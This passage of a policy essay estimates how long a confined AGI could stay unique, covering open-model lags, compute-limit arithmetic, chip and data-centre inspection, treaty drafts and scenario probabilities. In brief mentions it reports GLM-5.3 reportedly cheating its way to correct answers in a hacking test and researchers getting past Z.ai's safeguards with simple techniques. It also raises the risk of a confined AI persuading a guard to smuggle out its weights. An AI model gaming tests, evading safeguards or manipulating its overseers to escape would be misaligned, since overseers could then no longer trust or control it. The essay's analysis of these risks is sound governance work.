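In July AISI published a similar comparison for hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

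The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability and a four-month-old model in hacking ability.

| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag of the open-weight models |
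|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months would give CAISI's eight. But people who run private tests often rent the open models from outside companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks wider than it is.

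On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that "those models have now arrived". It was referring to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

Their evidence is fairly strong for one kind of attack. In a test on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if open ones look dangerous, so outside measurements are useful. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models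 of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview six months before that, so on this measure GLM-5.3 may still fall short of it.

GLM-5.3 is well behind the newest closed models. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in a test by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in separate tests, which were not identical, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve.

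That does little to help someone trying to confine a particular ability. A quarantine of Mythos Preview's hacking skill would have lasted only until a rival matched its April 2026 level, however far ahead Anthropic's newer models were by then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which is already available to the public, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

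Z.ai tried a short quarantine of its own. It first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and delayed publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Caution can therefore spread between rivals without a treaty. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards Z.ai had added in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

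Developers of closed models can catch up with a rival much faster than developers of open ones. AISI says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

These lags probably understate how long a confined AGI would stay unique. They are measured from when a developer releases or announces a model, which may be months after it first works. Rivals can also distil a model that is on sale, which they could not do with a confined one. But rivals would still know that someone had succeeded, and former employees would know roughly how. If nothing restrained other developers, a lead of about a year seems a more reasonable guess than a lead of ten years.

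### The arithmetic of a compute limit

A ban on large training runs might hold rivals back for longer. Suppose the law forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit proposed for MAGIC, and some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. That is Epoch's estimate, which it labels speculative, of the compute behind Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Training would have to become 500 times more efficient before anyone could legally produce the ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the wait is:

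years = log(500) / log(r)

The answer depends heavily on r, and researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of 20. The usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the wait could be anything from 3.7 to 10.5 years.

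Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates a gain of about six times a year, also with wide uncertainty. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The median of his trends was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60. He warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

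| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.5 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 2.2 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 |

The lowest rate, threefold, covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's rates, which are the highest, also include later training and describe followers, who know what is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. A government worried about followers should probably give Scher's rates more weight.

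Epoch AI's own table contains an even more extreme case. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4's score in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4 came out. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's compute. But comparing it with Grok 4 exaggerates how much the compute needed fell, because GPT-5 had already scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of its compute. xAI seems to have used far more than it needed, so the largest run that has produced an ability is a poor guide to where to set a limit.

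A ban would slow the discovery of better training methods. Developers find them partly by running large experiments, which would be illegal, and they would have no stronger legal model to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past gain from better methods appears only in large training runs, so small models have improved more slowly than the usual figure suggests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI may help produce many basic advances in training as early as 2027, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). A confined AGI that worked on AI research could add to these advances if its results got out.

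Two to six years is a reasonable planning estimate for how long others could be kept from building the same thing, though a shorter delay would not be surprising. That is several times longer than the four to eight months by which open-weight models now trail the leading models. It is still much too short for a lasting split between confined AGI and widely used narrow AI, unless the limit falls.

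### What a falling limit would do to ordinary AI

Under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, companies would get more from the same compute each year, and their translation programs, coding assistants and chatbots would improve until they reached the ability the limit was meant to prevent. If the regulator lowered the limit as fast as efficiency rose, the best legal model would stay as capable as it was in the year the law took effect, though businesses could still find new uses for it and run it on cheaper chips.

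Even the starting limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. All the open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 for which Epoch estimates training compute used more than that, mostly by a factor of four to six, and GPT-4 used 21 times the limit in 2023. A start-up that trained a rival to any of these models from scratch would break the law.

A falling compute limit would eventually restrict narrow systems too. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A limit that started at 10^24 would reach that level in a little under eight years if it fell threefold each year, and in about three if it fell 16-fold. Exempting models trained only on data such as proteins or weather records could solve this, but inspectors would then have to examine the training data as well as the amount of compute, and companies would have a strong incentive to misdescribe their data.

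The regulator could keep the limit fixed for a few years and lower it only when tests showed that small models were getting dangerous. This would cost the economy less, but the tests would have to give enough warning. A developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model before the regulator finished testing it.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed treaty text for such a ban, in their 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that the members don't trust one another, so most of the draft is about verifying compliance.

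Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from factory and sales records and trace each batch to its buyer. Under the draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move to a declared site. This threshold is meant to leave small users alone. An H100 does about a million billion operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

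Old chips are hard to track because nobody kept a complete register of sales. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, so Nvidia's records would cover only part of the country's supply.

Inspectors would then visit the data centres. Satellite images and electricity records could help them find undeclared sites, though these methods work far better for large training runs than for small ones. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 58,000 chips at full speed. With cooling, they would draw around 80 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period takes only 116 chips, or about fifteen ordinary servers. Real runs use chips less efficiently and might need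 two or three times as many, but the servers would still fit in a small room. One person with one or two chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in a few months.

A limit on training compute can be lowered to keep up with better methods, but this creates a serious difficulty. A lower limit forbids smaller runs, which don't need huge data centres and can be done in places that inspectors can't find.

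Legal data centres also need monitoring. A site with 100,000 chips, about what OpenAI used to train Astra, could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so an annual inspection would be useless. Inspectors would need continuous evidence that the chips were running existing models for customers, not training new ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. The developer would later show an inspector a record of the training that produced those snapshots, and the inspector could rerun parts of that training to check whether the results matched.

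Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these into a reliable system, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the parts.

Finally, the MIRI draft would ban some research. A better training method weakens the compute limit for everybody, so members would have to stop their scientists from looking for one. They would rely on legal penalties, interviews and whistleblowers. This seems the weakest part of the draft, because ideas about training are harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers and need electricity, and such ideas could also come from a country that never signed.

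### Objections to the MIRI draft

Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds, the draft's central instrument, a year before the draft appeared. Her paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Developers can improve a model with better data, or by letting it reason for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations misses much of this.

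Hooker was writing mainly about thresholds that trigger extra paperwork. Her objection is very strong there, since a regulator who looks only at large models will overlook a dangerous small one. It is weaker against an outright ban set far below the frontier. MIRI's limit only has to be low enough that no model under it is dangerous, and the draft lets members revise it. But Hooker's point about change still applies, because a limit with a wide safety margin in 2025 may have very little by 2028.

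Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, but they concede that the political will did not exist. A state might also use the inspections to learn about a rival's military computing, or sign and then build chips in secret. Members would have to decide how much suspicion justified punishment. The draft can specify a procedure for this, but no procedure will make a government confident that a nuclear power has disclosed all its facilities.

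A treaty might still be worth having even if some parties cheat. A secret laboratory with 500 chips would be far behind an open industry with millions, and it could not hire publicly or sell its product. An imperfect ban could delay AGI for a long time if AGI turns out to need huge training runs, but hardly any ban would work if it needs only a clever method and a few hundred chips.

### Pachocki's common limits

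The common limits that Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 do not depend on compute. His essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", would base them on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(average of log(probability given to the actual next token))

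A lower number means better predictions, and small gains in prediction have apparently brought very large gains in ability. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more dramatic new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at 0.76, and would reach about 50 per cent at 0.68 to 0.7.

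The great advantage of a limit like this over a compute threshold is that better training methods don't weaken it. A company that found a way to train with 500 times less compute would reach the same score sooner, and would have to stop there.

But it would be much harder to verify. An inspector can count chips from outside a company, whereas measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a test that everyone accepts. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its competitors have never seen. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki admits labs use different data, the score doesn't correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit and make the model much stronger with further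 training.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two more criticisms of the measure. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says different labs' scores are not directly comparable. The second objection is more serious for a treaty. Labs could overcome it by sharing a secret test set through a neutral body, but they would have to trust that body with their models.

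Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also left open who would verify it. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public response from other labs.

### What the existing promises require

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside evaluators and, according to ANI, for coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Tom's Hardware points out that the company released two new models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, shortly after the essay. The releases were consistent with that limited commitment. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition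 law unless a government gave them permission.

The American government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit what the companies may build.

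Four days earlier, the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China after Trump met Xi Jinping. It includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement uses a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and any treaty like MIRI's would have to begin with the same two governments. But the dialogue, as announced, doesn't require either government to limit or inspect anything.

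| Measure | What it asks for | Legally binding? | Does it forbid building AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge for Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | No | No |
| Pachocki's common limits | A shared stopping point, not yet chosen | No | Possibly, if companies agreed |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | No | No |
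| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, security and incident reports for the largest models | Yes | No |
| California law | Published safety plans and summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |

The European Union presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's main threshold is 10^26. A company that exceeds these thresholds has more duties but may continue training. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

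Governments have stronger powers that they can choose to use. The June order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic is an American company that kept the weights on its own machines. The same order could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3, because people outside American jurisdiction already had their own copies.

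## How likely a lasting split is, compared with other outcomes

No major AI law or agreement yet forbids companies from building and selling AGI. Confining AGI for years while narrow AI spread would take far more restraint than governments and companies have shown so far. At least five other outcomes are possible, and most require less restraint.

### Five alternatives

Developers could release AGI with safeguards, selling it to nearly anyone while keeping the weights private and blocking some dangerous requests. This outcome is most likely if competition stays fierce and the dangers stay within a few subjects that filters can recognise. It would continue the approach Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took in 2026. It may already have begun, if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI.

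In a moving gap, developers would use each new model internally for some months before releasing it, and by then their staff would be using a better one. This outcome is more likely if unreleased models are very useful for research, safety checks take longer, and rivals are too close for any developer to hold a model back for years.

The gap between building an AI model and releasing it has varied. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Redwood, a safety research group, thinks competition now makes companies release models fairly soon after testing them. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project guesses that the public hears of a new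 frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. It expects the same delay for AGI, which it defines as matching the best humans at every cognitive task. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such intervals "adaptation buffers". She thinks using them well is more realistic than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

Governments could also halt development before anyone builds AGI, leaving companies with narrow AI and weaker general models. This would be more likely after a frightening accident, an agreement between the United States and China, or evidence that AGI needs training runs large enough for inspectors to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors a halt over its other scenarios. It suggests that leaders could decide tomorrow to build an "Off Switch" for dangerous AI work, although building it would probably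 take months or more.

A company or a state could keep AGI for its own use, perhaps secretly. This becomes more likely if one developer gets well ahead, or if AGI speeds up research so much that selling it would give away the advantage. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes a mild case from 2025, when OpenAI planned to hold back for months a model that could achieve a gold-medal score in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. In the AI Frontiers version of the report, they warn that developers may never release some important systems. The security measures could be identical to those used to quarantine an AGI, but the owner would be trying to use it to affect the outside world as much as possible.

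Finally, AGI could be on sale everywhere and still change the economy slowly. This is likely if it remains unreliable at tasks where mistakes are expensive, if the law makes users pay for those mistakes, or if organisations have to rearrange their work before they gain much from AGI.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They give no probability for this.

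"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. A laboratory can make great progress in invention with little progress in the other three stages.

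Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy.

AI faces similar delays, particularly where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess after a few hours of playing itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but they have taken over two decades to develop because developers can't let a car learn by crashing a million times. A tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases when doctors used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed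 antibiotics for sepsis.

A count of users can also exaggerate how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. In September 2025 they added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI introduced them. Most users had apparently never chosen a model from the menu, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

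Adoption has grown since then. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use it in a little under five years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

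These figures fit the essay's account, although a few years of data can't show whether the full process will take ten years or forty. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI spreads slowly but suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to design better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement. That concession matters more now that Anthropic claims Claude led a quarter of its research in August 2026.

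### Why slow adoption can look like a quarantine

Slow adoption of AGI could reasonably be mistaken for confinement. Suppose AGI has been on sale for three years. A hospital uses narrow systems to read scans and schedule operations, but hasn't bought an AGI because its insurer won't cover the AGI's mistakes. Most schools, courts and factories have made similar decisions. AGI would then be in use at a few technology companies, and narrow AI nearly everywhere else.

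A quarantine would stop a hospital from buying AGI even if its insurer approved, whereas a hospital held back only by its insurer could start using AGI as soon as the insurer changed its mind.

Adoption statistics alone aren't enough to distinguish AI that is confined from AI that is available but little used. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, says that adoption of very capable AI could be low if access is heavily constrained, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. An investigator would have to find out who had tried to get the system and why they had failed.

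The difference matters most for safety. Hospitals may take years to adopt AGI, but attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Slow adoption therefore delays many of AGI's benefits without giving the protection that a quarantine is meant to provide.

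### What published scenarios and forecasts cover

No one seems to have published an estimate of the chance that AGI will stay confined while narrow AI transforms the economy. The main scenario sets from 2025 and 2026 sort possible futures into other categories.

In a report, the Government Office for Science describes five possible worlds in 2030 but declines to say how likely each is. AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in two of them and outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks in a third. None of the scenario summaries describes a confined AGI alongside widespread narrow AI. The closest match is one end of the report's scale for access to AI, where high costs and "contained releases" keep the public from using frontier systems.

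The way the scenarios were chosen may help explain the omission. For the first edition, the office identified five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Its staff eliminated the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. The new edition also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, which mostly rules out a very capable system that hardly anyone is allowed to use.

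The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These bear on whether anyone builds AGI but don't cover what the builder does with it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* comes closer to describing the economic side of a split. In its gradual scenarios, progress levels off and companies turn to narrower systems for particular uses. But they do so because general AI has disappointed them, so these scenarios include no AGI to confine.

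*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* focuses more on who controls the technology. Besides a halt, it considers an American national project that leads to global dominance, private development with little government intervention, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous projects. It concludes that the last two are neither stable nor safe enough. The national project might physically confine its AGI, but a government seeking dominance would presumably use it.

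Forecasts are more helpful on the individual conditions for a lasting split. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where users predict future events, was that someone would announce the first general AI system in June 2033. By July 2026, it had moved to October 2032. The question requires a public announcement, so an AGI that its owner kept secret wouldn't count.

Another Metaculus question deals with secrecy directly. *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, posted by a user called uganda, asked how many hours historians would then conclude had passed between the AGI coming online and the public learning of it. The median forecast was 1,207 hours, or about 50 days, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from nine days to about seven months. Forecasters gave a 17 per cent chance that the gap would exceed 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months.

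This evidence is thin, since only 60 people had answered and the available figures appear to date from 2024. An AGI can also be publicly known and still confined, as the smallpox virus is, or be on sale for months before anyone agrees that it is AGI. Still, few of these forecasters expected a developer to hide an AGI for years.

### Multiplying the conditions

A split world needs five things to happen: someone builds AGI, decides to confine it and manages to hold it, no rival releases an equal, and narrow AI is good enough to transform the economy. The chance of all five is a product:

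chance of a split = P(built) × P(confined, if built) × P(held, if confined) × P(no equal released, if held) × P(narrow AI suffices, if all the others happen)

If each of these five steps has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of a split is their product, about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a series of fairly likely steps can produce an unlikely result. A single unlikely step can lower the chance even more. If four steps have a 90 per cent chance and one has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a split is under 7 per cent.

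The "if" in each term matters because the conditions are linked. A strong treaty, for example, could make a developer more willing to confine its AGI, pay for better guards and stop rivals. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a treaty. With it, there is an 80 per cent chance that the developer confines its AGI, and the same chance that the confinement holds and that rivals are stopped. Without it, those chances are 10, 50 and 10 per cent. The overall chances are then 31, 59 and 31 per cent, which multiply to about 6 per cent. But the chance of getting all three is about 16 per cent, because the treaty makes them more likely to succeed or fail together.

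Dependence can also make a split less likely, because whatever makes AGI easier to build can make it harder to keep unique. Suppose AGI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to build. If it's easy, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone builds it, but only a 10 per cent chance that no rival releases an equal. If it's hard, those chances are 45 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 70 and 50 per cent, gives a 35 per cent chance of both, but the true figure is 25 per cent.

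In principle, links between the conditions can greatly change the chance of a lasting split. If five conditions have an average chance of 70 per cent, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the range is 50 to 90 per cent. An estimate of how likely a split is therefore means little without an explanation of what might cause several conditions to hold or fail together.

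Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons to think that rivals probably can't be stopped. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck and its basic techniques are widely known. They think restrictions can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. To enforce them for longer, governments would need to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit even paid access over the internet. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

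They are more optimistic about keeping a system confined. In their 2025 essay, they argued that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI themselves, which would make it easier to control, especially if it can't persuade people to act against their own interests. That argument is weaker since Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to give to charity is different from persuading a guard to smuggle out a model's weights, but the result may justify slightly more concern that AI could do the latter.

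### How long a split might last

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions doesn't account for how long confinement lasts. An AGI confined for six months and one confined for 60 years could both count as a success, but only the second would be a lasting split.

Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the AGI leaks, a rival matches it or its owner releases it. The chance that the quarantine survives n years is then:

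chance of survival = 0.8^n

It has a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years and an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten.

| Yearly chance that the quarantine ends | Still intact after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 40% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

For the split to have an even chance of lasting 50 years, its yearly chance of failure would have to be about 1.4 per cent, including the risks from theft, rivals and future chief executives.

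Better security may not help much. A total annual risk of about 20 per cent could consist of a 3 per cent chance of a leak, a 10 per cent chance that a rival matches the system and an 8 per cent chance that the owner releases it. If perfect security eliminated leaks, the chance of confinement lasting ten years would rise only from 11 to 15 per cent. Halving the other two risks, with leaks still at 3 per cent, would raise it to about 29 per cent. With these numbers, an owner who cared about the next decade should put more effort into a treaty and into binding its own successors than into security.

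The risk may also change from year to year. As training gets cheaper, more rivals can build an equally capable system, so the chance that one of them does probably rises. If the total annual risk began at 10 per cent and rose by 10 percentage points a year, the quarantine would have only a 15 per cent chance of lasting five years.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk that a quarantine ends, however, makes a lasting split more likely. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per cent a year. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance of lasting ten years is 31 per cent instead of 11, almost entirely because of the safer case. A quarantine that had already lasted a decade would therefore probably face the lower risk.

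The owner would also need to stop making the system stronger. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that superintelligence would arrive about 33 months after a weak form of AGI. If the staff improved their AGI at that pace, a facility designed for an AGI could be holding a system much harder to contain within three years.

### Comparing the likelihoods

A rough estimate of the chance of a lasting split can combine the two calculations. The yearly risk already covers leaks, rivals and release by the owner, so it replaces the separate chances of holding the AGI and stopping rivals. Reasonable guesses for the remaining chances might be 80 per cent that someone builds AGI, 15 per cent that the builder tries to confine it for years, and 60 per cent that narrow AI is good enough. The second figure is low because developers have so far withheld their commercial models for only weeks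 or months. The third would be much lower if narrow AI did not include weaker general models restricted to particular jobs.

These guesses give about a 7 per cent chance that a serious attempt at a split begins in a world where narrow AI can do the economic work. If the split then has a 20 per cent risk of ending each year, the chance of one that lasts five years is a little over 2 per cent, and the chance of one that lasts ten is under 1 per cent. These figures could be several times too low if a treaty raised all the odds at once, but a ten-year split would probably still have no more than a few per cent chance.

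A temporary split is much more likely than a lasting one. A developer could easily keep an AGI in-house for six months while it tested the system, fixed safeguards and sold older products. But if it then released that AGI and kept a newer one in-house, the public would always be a few months behind, and no particular ability would stay confined.

Release with safeguards and a moving gap seem the most likely outcomes, and they can happen together. Both fit how developers already make money, and neither requires rivals to agree. Slow economic change could accompany either, and adoption figures so far make that quite plausible.

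Permanent exclusive use seems less likely, because a company would have to give up sales and stay ahead of its rivals. Exclusive use is more likely in a government project, where officials may care more about military advantage than revenue, or temporarily, in a company that has found its AGI especially good at research.

A halt before AGI would probably require a disaster or a major political change, but it is still somewhat more likely than a lasting split. A split would need most of the same inspections and penalties to stop everyone else from building AGI, plus a well-guarded exception for one group. That exception could make a treaty easier to sign if every country expected to share the medicines the group developed, but it would also give every country a reason to wonder what else the group was making.
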